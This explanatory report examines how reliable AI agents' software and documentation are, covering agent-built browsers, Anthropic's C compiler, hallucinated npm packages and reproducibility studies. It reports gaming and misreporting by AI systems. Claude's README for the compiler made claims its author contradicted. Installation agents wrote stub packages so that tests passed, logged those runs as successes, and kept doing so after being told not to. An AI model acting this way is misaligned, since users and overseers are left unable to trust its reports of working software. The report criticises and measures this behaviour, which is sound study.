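In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, embedding-shape reports using GPT-5.2, as Cursor had, so the model does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a programmer directed the smaller browser's agent throughout. The projects also differed in scope. The smaller browser has no JavaScript, according to a passage by its developer quoted in Feedbagel's *Building a Basic HTML/CSS Browser Using Human Intelligence and AI Assistance*. Part of FastRender's code was for a JavaScript engine and other unfinished systems. Nobody seems to have run both browsers on the same test pages. But the smaller one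 needed only about one-eightieth as much code as FastRender to show what people could see in January, a mostly correct page without JavaScript.

Cursor's SQLite experiment is better evidence, because Lin gave both versions of the harness the same task and the same models. Lin scored the results with tests that the agents didn't know existed. The table gives the amount of code and the share of tests passed in two of the comparisons.

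| Models | Harness | Lines of engine code | Tests passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | Old | 64,305 | 100% |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | New | 9,908 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | Old | 19,013 | 97% |
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | New | 4,645 | 100% |

With Fable 5, the old harness used more than six times as much code as the new one to pass the same tests. With Opus 4.8, it used four times as much and passed slightly fewer. Some of the extra code may have been useful in ways the tests didn't measure, but Lin also found duplication. In the old harness's Grok 4.5 run, planners without information about each other's work had created 54 packages, including three for SQL. The new harness needed nine. The number of commits was an equally misleading measure of progress, since the old run made commits about 70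 times as fast as the new one and got stuck.

A large codebase can also work well. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a browser that Claude wrote in seven weeks, with about 400,000 lines of Rust and another 500,000 lines of tests. The browser has its own JavaScript engine, and Rašić uses it for everyday reading. It places all 2,745 elements of a page on the BBC's site within two pixels of where Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, puts them. Complex JavaScript applications are still a weakness.

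Rašić made no technical decisions and doesn't read Rust. This is good evidence against Terzian's prediction that unsupervised agents would produce only chaos, although Rašić was using much newer models than Cursor had in January. Claude began by working on many features in parallel, and the agents kept creating conflicts by editing the same files. Rašić then told it to finish, review and test one feature before starting the next, and the project has run smoothly since.

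The goal was also easier to check than "a web browser from scratch". Rašić gave Claude a list of websites that had to work, such as the BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub, so someone who couldn't read the code could test the browser by opening each one.

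## Anthropic's C compiler: a project published with its known gaps

A C compiler is easier to check than a browser, because programmers have written large collections of test programs with known results. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that its agents had written, with the full source code and a list of its faults. Cursor had published no such list with FastRender three weeks earlier. But within hours of the compiler's release, someone reported that the example program in its README did not compile.

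Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes his experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks without internet access and wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Carlini reports that Claude's C Compiler (CCC) can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel (the core of the operating system) for three processor families. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux.

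### What the agents wrote and what they borrowed

Turning C code into a program takes four steps, though people often use "compiler" for the whole process. The table shows which tool did each step in Carlini's demonstration. It follows the explanation in *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the two compilers.

| Step | What it does | Tool in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor | Inserts the shared files, called headers, that the program asks for, and expands abbreviations | CCC |
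| Compiler | Translates C into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions | CCC, except for some startup code |
| Assembler | Turns assembly language into machine code, stored in object files | GCC's |
| Linker | Joins the object files into one program and connects references between them | GCC's |

The exception is the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, which most PCs use. These processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for this code. CCC's version took over 60 kilobytes, so Claude "simply cheats here", Carlini writes, by having CCC call GCC to produce it.

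Carlini disclosed all of this in the post, which describes CCC as "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". Carlini also reported that CCC's own assembler and linker were still somewhat buggy, that it could not build every project, and that the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

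### A README with a warning about itself

The repository's README, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, has one paragraph written by a person. That paragraph states that Claude wrote all the code and the rest of the documentation, that nobody has validated the code, and that readers should not use it. It also warns that the docs "may be wrong and make claims that are false."

The warning was justified. Further down the README, Claude wrote that CCC "works as a drop-in GCC replacement", although Carlini had said it was not one. The README also says that CCC uses its own assembler and linker by default and needs no outside tools.

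The accounts of the assembler and linker may differ partly because they were written at different times, since Carlini planned to have Claude keep adding changes after publication. But *CCC vs GCC*, published on 8 February, already repeats the README's claim that the agents had implemented both, so if the assembler and linker went from "somewhat buggy" to finished, it took three days at most.

Carlini's list in the post is more useful than a general warning because it names particular gaps, so readers know which statements to distrust. Some of Claude's own documentation is useful in the same way. For example, C programmers write `_Atomic` to mark data that several parts of a program may change at the same time. According to the README's list of known limitations, CCC accepts the word but treats the data as ordinary. This gap is much like the stubbed PDF export in the invoicing program, except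 that Claude documented this one.

Each agent session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive READMEs and progress notes. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found a detailed README in each of the 32 source directories.

### Why "hello world" did not compile

The README's first example is a short C program that prints "Hello from CCC!". Programmers often use such "hello world" programs to check that a compiler works. *CCC vs GCC* reports that on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, CCC stopped because it could not find two headers, `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`. By 8 February the bug report had 288 thumbs-up and more than 200 comments.

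The example includes only one header, `stdio.h`, which covers printing. CCC found it, but `stdio.h` itself needs the other two, which normally come with the compiler, not with the operating system's C library. Clang, another major C compiler, ships its own copies, as its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains. CCC came with some headers for special processor instructions but relied on GCC's copies of these two.

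A programmer called figitaki traced the fault the day after publication. *Fix #1* (figitaki, 2026) explains that the agents had written a fixed list of folders to search for GCC's headers. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, but Fedora 43 and Ubuntu 26.04 come with version 15 or later, which keeps its headers in a folder named after the new version.

The proposed fix adds folders for versions 15 and 16. For Fedora it also adds 13 and 14, which suggests that some older Fedora systems had the same problem. Commenters soon named other systems that the longer list would still miss. figitaki acknowledged that getting the header location from GCC itself would be more robust, but wanted to keep the change small. Nobody had accepted the fix by the end of April.

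The example program and the command for compiling it were correct, but the instructions were incomplete. They listed Rust, Linux, the system's headers and a C library as requirements, but did not mention GCC for ordinary use, although the example needed a version between 10 and 14 in a particular folder. On a machine that met this requirement, the example would work. *CCC vs GCC* used Debian with GCC 14.2 for its main tests and did not have this problem. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compiled programs using `stdio.h` and `stdarg.h` on Google's Cloud Shell a week after publication, and they ran correctly.

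The agents wrote their own assembler and linker to remove CCC's dependence on GCC, but part of that dependence remained, and the documentation doesn't mention it. Users could have learned what they needed from one more line under "Prerequisites", but that line would have contradicted the README's claim that CCC needs no outside tools.

### How the tests guided the agents

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Each agent ran in a loop without a person or another agent directing it. It chose a task, claimed it by adding a small text file to the shared repository, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and submitted the result, and then a new session started. The tests largely determined what the agents worked on, so Carlini wanted them to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

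The established test suites worked well at first because they contain hundreds of small, separate programs, and each agent could pick a different failing test. Once CCC passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source project, such as SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide up, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then used GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, CCC had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the agent could move more of CCC's files to GCC and retest until it had narrowed down the fault. Since the agents had different files, they could work on different bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together despite working separately, and finding them took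 a further search.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules to stop agents from submitting such changes. Cursor had abandoned a similar rule for FastRender because it brought hundreds of agents to a halt. Carlini had only 16 agents, and a fast option let each one run its own fixed sample of 1% or 10% of the tests.

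None of this would have caught the "hello world" bug, because the tests ran many C programs but apparently not on many kinds of machine. The agents' machines also needed GCC for the kernel test, so GCC's headers were available whenever CCC needed them.

A compiler that passed 99% of a test suite on the agents' machines could pass almost none of it on Fedora 43. Every program that uses `stdio.h` would stop there with the same error as the example, because one folder is missing from a list. Anyone following the README in a clean environment on a newer version of Linux would have found the problem in minutes.

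The 99% figure also comes from tests that the agents had been using as a to-do list, so it is better evidence of how much of the list they had completed than of how CCC would handle new programs.

### Programs the agents had not seen

Researchers often test compilers on randomly generated programs. Csmith generates a random C program, which the tester compiles with two compilers, then runs both versions and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler has produced a program that runs but does the wrong thing. This error, called a miscompilation, is worse than an error message because the user may never notice it. A second tool, YARPGen, works out the correct result itself.

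Regehr (2026) cites a bug report in which CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr's research group created both tools. Random programs contain a lot of awkward arithmetic that people rarely write, so CCC would probably fail less often on ordinary code. But these failure rates are high for a compiler that passed 99% of the tests in most suites.

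Regehr reduced each failure from YARPGen to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it. Many of the bugs involved confusion between signed numbers, which can be negative, and unsigned ones, which can't. In C, the negative of an unsigned 8 wraps around to 4,294,967,288 on a typical machine, but CCC could treat it as minus 8. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no miscompilations. The fixes are in Regehr's own copy of the project. Regehr gave Codex no guidance beyond the short failing programs and two reliable compilers for comparison, and did not review the quality of the fixes.

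Chris Lattner, who built Clang, called CCC a "competent textbook implementation" in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), but thought several of its design choices served to pass tests. He expected it to do poorly on code outside its test suite. The "hello world" bug and the first random tests support that view, but a compiler made only to pass its tests would probably have needed far more than 11 repairs. Regehr thought CCC could easily have been so specialised that no small set of fixes would help. However, the random programs use only part of C, and Regehr expects more bugs in the rest.

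CCC also fails to report some faulty code. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested both compilers on six deliberately faulty programs. GCC reported a problem in all six and CCC in two. CCC silently accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. The tests described in CCC's README compile a program, run it and compare its output with the expected output. A program that the compiler should refuse does not fit this format, which may be why the agents neglected such cases.

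CCC did much better on valid programs in the same comparison. Its results matched GCC's for decimal arithmetic, functions that take a variable number of arguments and several newer C features.

*CCC vs GCC* found mixed results for larger software. SQLite compiled with CCC gave correct answers, but a benchmark that took 10 seconds with unoptimised GCC took over two hours. Carlini had disclosed that CCC's programs were slow, but few readers would have expected a slowdown of more than 700 times.

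Nearly all the extra time came from one query, which ran about 158,000 times slower in CCC's version of SQLite than in GCC's. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to inefficient code repeated about a billion times, but repeating a step doesn't change how much slower it is in one version than in the other. GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, too fast for a billion steps, so it must have used a shortcut that CCC's version missed. CCC may have miscompiled the part of SQLite that chooses how to search. The answers would still be correct, so a test that checks only the answers would not detect the error.

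CCC also compiled all 2,844 C files in the tester's Linux kernel without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the errors to faulty object-file entries that the linker needs to connect the files. The tester had turned on GCC's help for the 16-bit startup code but not the option to use GCC's assembler, so CCC's own assembler probably wrote those entries. Carlini's demonstration build may have succeeded because it used GCC's assembler. The failure may therefore lie in CCC's assembler, one of the two parts that Carlini called buggy and the README presented as ready.

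Agents can also use random tests during development. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes jcc, a C compiler that agents wrote later that year in 123 hours. While they worked, its harness generated random programs with Csmith and ran them alongside established test suites. CCC seems to have undergone random testing of this kind only after publication.

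## Installation instructions: a nonexistent package and 300 projects run on clean machines

The "hello world" example for Anthropic's compiler failed on new Linux systems because the README left out a requirement, but users could install the missing files. An install command can also name a package that has never existed. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido reports finding one such command in 237 GitHub repositories by January 2026.

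The package was `react-codeshift`, supposedly a tool for updating programs that use React, a library for building web interfaces. Aikido sells protection against harmful packages and advertises it below the post, so it benefits if readers find the threat alarming. This is a reason to be cautious about Eriksen's interpretations, but the main finding is more solid because anyone could have checked it by searching GitHub.

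### One mistake, copied many times

Eriksen traced the command to a commit of 17 October 2025 in the repository wshobson/agents. The commit added 47 skills that a language model had written. A skill is a file of instructions that a coding agent loads for a certain kind of task. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run `react-codeshift`. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the skills.

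All 237 repositories got the command from this source. About 100 were forks (copies of a repository under another account) that kept the file in the same place. One user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. Somebody translated it into Japanese, and somebody else replaced `npx`, the program that runs the command, with its rival `bunx` but kept the invented package name. The 237 repositories therefore show how widely one error can spread, but they don't measure how often models make it.

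Another copy still contained the command in May 2026, as skills.sh's *React Modernization* shows. It includes these two commands, one after the other:

```
npm install -g jscodeshift
npx react-codeshift <transform> <path>
```

The first installs `jscodeshift`, a real tool for making the same edit across many files. The second runs the package that did not exist. Further down, the file uses `jscodeshift` correctly, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake from the file alone.

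Somebody had corrected the original by 7 March, when an automated security audit, Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), described commands that use jscodeshift instead. But forks don't receive corrections automatically. Snyk also warned about the corrected version because its instructions have the agent download and run code from an outside website.

Eriksen wrote that the command had reached no major repositories. That may be true of the copies, but the repository it came from was popular. By June, that repository had about 36,800 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and people had installed the skill about 8,800 times, according to the original skill's *React Modernization* page on skills.sh. Some of those installs were of the corrected version, so the total doesn't show how many people received the bad command.

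### What 86 downloads can show

If a tool isn't already on the machine, `npx` looks for a package of that name in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, and offers to download it. While `react-codeshift` was unregistered, this lookup failed with an error. On 14 January Eriksen registered the name with a harmless placeholder and tracked its downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3.

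Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to the registry copies and security scanners that download every new package, and the other 12 to agents following the skill. This is plausible, since Eriksen reports that downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day. But a download count doesn't identify the downloader. A person could have run the command from the same file, or another researcher could have downloaded the new package out of curiosity. In another post, *npx Confusion*, Eriksen treats a total of fewer than about 100 downloads as probably all noise, and `react-codeshift` had about 86.

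The count also leaves out any attempts in the three months before registration, because those would have failed without adding a download. Agents may have tried the command often or hardly at all in those months.

### Why an invented name looks right

Package hallucination is when a model names a software package that does not exist. Eriksen thinks the model made up this package's name by blending two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod (the React team's collection of ready-made code changes). The name follows the usual conventions and describes exactly what the user wants, so a reviewer has little reason to doubt it. In the first large study of package hallucination, 38% of the invented names were similar to real ones, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

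Reviewers also can't rely on memory, because npm has over four million registered names. Looking up `react-codeshift` in the registry would have exposed the problem before 14 January, but since then the lookup has returned a placeholder package. Reviewers therefore need to check whether a package exists, who published it and what it does.

Package names invented by models are a security risk because anyone can register an unclaimed name. If somebody publishes harmful code under one of these names, people and agents who follow the installation instructions may run it on their own machines. Programmers call this attack slopsquatting, a word that dates from April 2025.

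### How often models invent packages

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment by Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, who asked several models 2,500 programming questions and then published a harmless package under one of the names they had invented, `huggingface-cli`. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, far more than `react-codeshift`. But `huggingface-cli` was also a real command from a differently named package, so people could easily have made the same mistake without a model.

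*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of invented packages in generated code. The researchers collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and checked the packages in them against the Python and JavaScript registries. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats and 39% never did. Asking again would therefore not expose many of these errors, because the model repeats them.

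Recent leading models invent packages about as often as commercial models did in 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models from late 2025 and early 2026. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of their package references. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed among the strongest models.

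These figures come from a November 2026 revision that lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The biggest correction concerned Python, where a package and the code it provides can have different names. For example, a program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`. Churilov had counted many such correct lines as hallucinations.

All five models invented the same 104 names, more than half of which differ from a registered package's name by a single character. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, somebody registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that somebody had previously used to publish malware, which the registries then removed.

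Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, several of them small, and found that 24.7% of their Python package references were invented. Retrieving relevant information before the models answered cut this to 11.5%.

These studies measured what models write when they answer a question. A coding agent can run the install command, see the error and correct the name, so fewer invented package names should remain in a project that the agent has installed. But an agent that writes instructions for other agents, as in the wshobson/agents commit, may never run them.

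Shared skills can also help prevent attempts to install nonexistent packages. *an ai skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026) describes a skill that tells Claude Code to look up a package in the registry before recommending it. The skill's developer had seen Claude confidently suggest Ruby packages that didn't exist, and found that the skill prevented several failed installations. This is one person's experience over a few days, but the check takes little effort.

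### Human documentation makes a similar mistake

Eriksen became interested in the problem through the documentation for MikroORM, an established JavaScript database library. In July 2025 its instructions included the command `npx mikro-orm-esm`, but no package of that name existed. Eriksen searched npm for similar commands, and Aikido eventually registered 128 names. By late January 2026 the packages had been downloaded 121,539 times.

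Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads, and all three are real commands from packages with other names. For example, `depcruise` is a command from the package `dependency-cruiser`. `npx depcruise` works if that package is installed, but otherwise `npx` looks for a package called `depcruise`. The project's maintainers would be unlikely to notice the problem, because they already have the right package.

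Eriksen does not establish who wrote each reference. AI may have written some of them, and agents may have caused some of the downloads. Still, people can easily confuse a command with its package, and this case suggests that the mistake has sent far more traffic to nonexistent packages than `react-codeshift` received. Following the instructions on a clean machine would catch both kinds of error.

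### 300 projects on a clean machine

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) ran 300 AI-generated projects on clean machines. The projects came from giving the same 100 tasks to Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forty tasks were in Python, 35 in JavaScript and 25 in Java, and they included web scrapers, data analysis, machine learning and web servers.

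Every prompt asked for complete working code, a file listing all dependencies with their versions, and brief instructions. Each prompt also told the agent to provide "EVERYTHING needed for reproduction" and to make the project "100% reproducible" in a clean environment, so careless prompting is not a good explanation for the failures.

Before testing each project, the researchers reset the machine to the same 91 packages, so that nothing left over from one project could help the next one run. They then installed only the dependencies the agent had listed and ran the program. They counted a project as a failure if it needed any repair.

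Of the 300 projects, 205 ran (68.3%). The table gives the number that ran for each agent and language.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 32 of 40 | 21 of 35 | 20 of 25 | 73% |
| Gemini | 40 of 40 | 25 of 35 | 7 of 25 | 72% |
| Codex | 35 of 40 | 19 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 60% |
| All | 89% | 62% | 44% | 68% |

Fourteen of the 95 failed projects started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. Counting them as successes would raise the overall success rate to 73%. On the other hand, the invoicing program would probably have counted as a success despite its stubbed PDF export.

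Errors in the code caused 50 of the failures. Some agents had combined a project's files into one, which broke the references between them. Others had assumed the wrong file locations or written invalid configuration for Maven, the tool that builds Java projects. Another 16 projects, all from Codex and Gemini, were too malformed to run. Ten failed because the agent had not declared a package the program needed, and four because of conflicts with the operating system. The remaining 15 had other problems, such as two packages that required different versions of a third.

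Repairs took 15 minutes on average. Vangala and colleagues estimate that this adds up to about eight hours for every 100 projects, assuming that every failure takes the average time. That estimate may be too low, because they classified some projects as too malformed to process, and it is unclear how the average accounts for those. Fifteen minutes is a short delay for someone who can debug the project, but a person who relied on an agent because they can't program may be unable to fix it.

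### Three declared packages and 37 loaded ones

Projects in the study declared three dependencies but needed an average of 37 packages when they ran. The agent was not responsible for listing most of the other 34.

A package usually depends on other packages, which the package manager installs automatically. If a Python project declares only pandas, a data analysis library, the package manager pip also installs numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. It is normal for a project to install more packages than it declares, and programmers call the extra ones transitive dependencies.

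An undeclared dependency is a package that the program's own code uses but the agent left off the list. Suppose the invoicing program also uses bcrypt to protect passwords, but the list names only the PDF library. Pip installs the PDF library and everything that library needs. It doesn't check the program's code for other packages, so it doesn't install bcrypt. The installation appears to succeed, but the program then stops with the error "No module named bcrypt".

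Transitive dependencies normally don't break an installation the way undeclared ones can, but each adds code that needs updates and may contain security flaws, and a later version may behave differently. This is a reason to record the exact versions of everything installed, which package managers can do automatically.

An undeclared dependency does no immediate harm if another declared package requires it. In one of the study's examples, an agent declared scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib but not numpy, which the code also used. Vangala and colleagues counted numpy as missing, but pip would have installed it along with pandas.

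The measurement behind the figure of 37 is also doubtful. The figure is for Python projects, which loaded about 12.3 times as many packages as they declared, according to the paper's text. The text gives ratios of 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, and the study's headline figure of 13.5 is about the simple average of the three. But one of the paper's charts gives very different ratios: 2.5 for Python, 1.0 for JavaScript and 9.5 for Java. At 2.5, three declared packages would become seven or eight. The paper does not explain the difference.

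The paper's figures for undeclared dependencies also differ in places. A breakdown by agent and language lists them in 13 of the 300 projects (4.3%), but elsewhere the paper gives 13%. The breakdown lists five affected Claude projects, while a chart shows seven Claude failures from missing dependencies. These discrepancies are too small to change the main result. Only 10 of the 95 failures came from undeclared dependencies, and Vangala and colleagues acknowledge that faulty code was the bigger problem, although the paper's subtitle refers to "dependency gaps".

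### A larger test in 2026

Two of the same researchers, Vangala and Malik (2026), ran a larger version of the test the next year in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. They again tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, with 50 new tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, which produced 600 projects. Claude Code then repeated all its tasks twice, bringing the total to 1,000 runs. Each project ran in a fresh container holding little more than the language's basic tools. If it failed, the researchers pasted the error message into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times.

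The differences between agents in the first study did not recur. Gemini's first-attempt success rate for Python fell from 100% to 32%. Claude's rate fell from 80% to 18% for Java but rose from 60% to 96% for JavaScript. Codex stayed at 88% for Python. Averaged over the three agents, JavaScript now had a higher success rate (89%) than Python (69%), although Vangala and Malik describe Python as having the highest first-attempt success.

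The tasks, model versions and test machines had all changed, so it's unclear which change mattered most. But the first study advised organisations to choose an agent based on their programming language, and these results make that advice look premature.

With error messages to work from, Claude eventually got every project running in all four languages, and the other two agents reached at least 94% in each. Most repairs took three attempts or fewer. A person had to transfer the files to the container and the errors back to the agent, so an agent with direct access to a clean container could presumably have made many of these repairs before handing over the project.

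The C++ results show why installation instructions need to be tested on a clean machine. Claude's C++ projects failed 32 times on the first attempt, 28 of them because the container lacked a system library the project needed, such as OpenSSL or SQLite. Many developers' machines already have these libraries, so the same projects might well have worked there. Claude fixed all 28 after seeing the error. Codex's projects failed this way five times, and Gemini's never did.

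Vangala and Malik also recorded which packages each working program loaded. In JavaScript, about half of the declared packages were never loaded, and about 62% of the loaded packages were undeclared. Like the figure of 37, the second number sounds worse than it is, because these programs ran. In Python, the packages most often loaded without being declared were `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, which pandas installs automatically.

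Unneeded packages were a clearer fault. Claude added outside packages in 92% of the tasks that a language's standard library could handle alone. In Python, Java and C++, projects with longer dependency lists were less likely to run on the first attempt. The extra packages may not be the cause, since harder tasks may need more of them, but each added package is one more that can fail to install.

One successful installation also doesn't show that the project will install if an agent writes it again. Vangala and Malik could compare all three Claude runs for 183 combinations of task and language, and Claude never declared the same set of packages in all three. The installation test therefore needs repeating whenever an agent rewrites a project from scratch, even with the same agent and prompt.

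### When an agent does the installing

People also use agents to install software, so an agent could run the clean-machine test, but it may make a faulty project appear to work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a small student study, tested two installation agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, on projects that needed a package the agents couldn't get. One package, for example, was on a private server that required a password the agent didn't have. An honest agent could only report that the installation was impossible.

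Instead, the agents usually wrote a stub with the missing package's name, and the project's tests then passed. Both systems recorded most of these runs as successful. Repo2Run's own check requires only that the testing program can load the tests, not that they pass.

Matter then told SetupX in its prompt not to replace missing packages. It still replaced them in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. Putting the rule in the project's documentation helped even less, partly because many agents never opened the file.

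A simpler agent that Matter built did better when it had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, inventing no packages in 16 runs with two models. SetupX and Repo2Run needed a dedicated reporting tool before this approach worked, and Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

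## READMEs and pull request descriptions compared with the code

A project can install and run on a clean machine even if its README is wrong about what it does. Several studies from 2026 compare this kind of text with the code, and those that estimate an error rate usually put it at a few percent. But they mostly check things a program can look up, such as whether a named file exists. There is much less evidence about how often claims about features, such as "Export to PDF", are false.

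### File paths in READMEs and instruction files

Many repositories now contain instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, that describe the project's layout and rules. A coding agent loads them at the start of each session. Mistakes in these files can do more harm than mistakes in a README, because an agent may act on an error, such as a wrong folder location, that a person would ask somebody about. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an outdated file specified floating-point numbers for amounts of money, which can cause rounding errors. Agents followed the file even though the existing code used whole cents.

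In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked the file and folder paths in both kinds of document across 3,346 open-source projects. A program extracted each path and looked for it in the repository. Ghimire then reviewed a random sample of the missing paths by hand, using labels that a language model had proposed.

| | READMEs | Instruction files |
|---|---:|---:|
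| Paths checked | 1,857 | 41,090 |
| Not found by the program | 226 (12.2%) | 2,182 (5.3%) |
| Real errors in the reviewed sample | 35 of 120 (29%) | 76 of 180 (42%) |
| Estimated share of all paths that are wrong | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The last row is the product of the two percentages above it, which is about 3.5% for READMEs (29% of 12.2%) and about 2.2% for instruction files (42% of 5.3%). Most of the missing README paths were not mistakes, often because they referred to files in the reader's own project. Ghimire and Damian regard the two final rates as similar.

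About 98% of the paths in instruction files are correct, but a correct path only shows that the file exists. If the invoicing program's README says that PDF export is in `src/export_pdf.py`, a program that checks paths would find the file and count the path as correct, even if the function inside is a stub.

The study also provides only limited evidence about AI authorship. About a quarter of the instruction files first appeared in a commit with a visible trace of a coding agent. The program failed to find 4.9% of the paths in those files and 5.5% in the others, so there is no sign that files written by agents are less accurate. However, agents often leave no trace. The projects were also established ones, with a median of 36 contributors, and the results could be very different for a repository that one person generated in an afternoon.

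### Statements that were never true

Ghimire and Damian checked each project's history for the 2,182 missing paths in instruction files and found that 1,737 had never existed while the statement naming them was in the file. The other 445 had existed when somebody wrote them down but disappeared later, which is how people usually explain wrong documentation.

Many of those 1,737 were false alarms, such as made-up example paths. In the reviewed sample, 31% of the paths that had never existed were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 that had disappeared. Applying these rates to the full numbers gives roughly 540 paths that were wrong from the start and 420 that became outdated, so about 56% of the estimated errors were there from the start.

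Some of these paths belonged to a planned layout that nobody had built, and others seem to have been invented. Some had the wrong capitalization because somebody had renamed the file before the statement was written. In 27 of the 76 real errors in the sample, a file of the same name existed elsewhere in the repository.

The study followed initially correct paths for a median of only 1.7 months, so the 56% might be lower over a longer period. In that time 2.6% of them became outdated, and somebody corrected or removed 61% of those, usually in the same commit that changed the code. Developers, or their agents, seem reasonably good at updating a path when they move the file.

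Tools that look for outdated documentation don't help either. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, applied the method Tan and colleagues used on READMEs to the instruction files of 356 repositories. They found at least one outdated reference in 23.0% of the repositories, but only 1.27% of all references were outdated. One of them checked 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were actually outdated.

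As with READMEs, the method ignores names that were not in the code to begin with, which excluded 11,406 of 29,454 possible names. Most were probably ordinary words that looked like code, but they would also include any function a model had made up.

Ghimire and Damian found a clearer case of documentation that was false from the start in rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. Of the 184 rules they could check, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of those, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One file forbids a library in the project's business code, which was using it in 107 places.

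These rules mostly seem to describe the program a team wanted. That may be harmless if the file says so. A few files did, for example by noting that a library was "being phased out". Feature lists can have the same problem, and a separate list of goals can help, like the one in FastRender's later README.

### How READU detects documentation errors

File paths are only a small part of what documentation contains. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, describe a tool that looks for a much wider range of errors. It examines one commit at a time and asks whether that change made the documentation wrong:

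1. A filter discards commits that are unlikely to affect the documentation. It keeps every commit that edits a documentation file and uses a language model to judge the rest.
2. An agent searches the repository for documentation that contradicts the code, the configuration or another document.
3. At the same time, another agent compares the documentation with facts outside the repository, for example by opening a link or looking up a package in its registry.
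4. A language model reviews the alerts. It removes duplicates, guesses and errors that are older than the commit.
5. An agent writes a correction for each remaining alert.

In Linux, for instance, a commit renamed part of a device driver interface from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but the guide for driver developers still used the old name. READU found the contradiction and wrote a correction, which the Linux maintainers accepted.

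Baek and colleagues ran READU on the latest 1,000 commits from each of six popular projects. It raised 325 alerts, of which 244 were correct, a precision of 75%. Another 32 alerts were for plausible errors that were older than the commit, so they counted as false alarms, although a maintainer might still want to know about them. The table shows the kinds of error among the 244 correct alerts, except for one typo.

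| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The documentation gives values or behaviour that differ from the code | 81 | A README says that image generation takes a fixed 30 steps, but the default in the code is 9 |
| An outside reference is wrong | 63 | An install command downloads a script from an address where there is nothing |
| The documentation leaves out a new feature or option | 48 | A list of message fields omits one of them |
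| Usage instructions don't work | 27 | A build command lacks a setting that the code requires |
| Documents disagree with each other | 24 | The Italian page gives an older minimum version of Rust than the English one |

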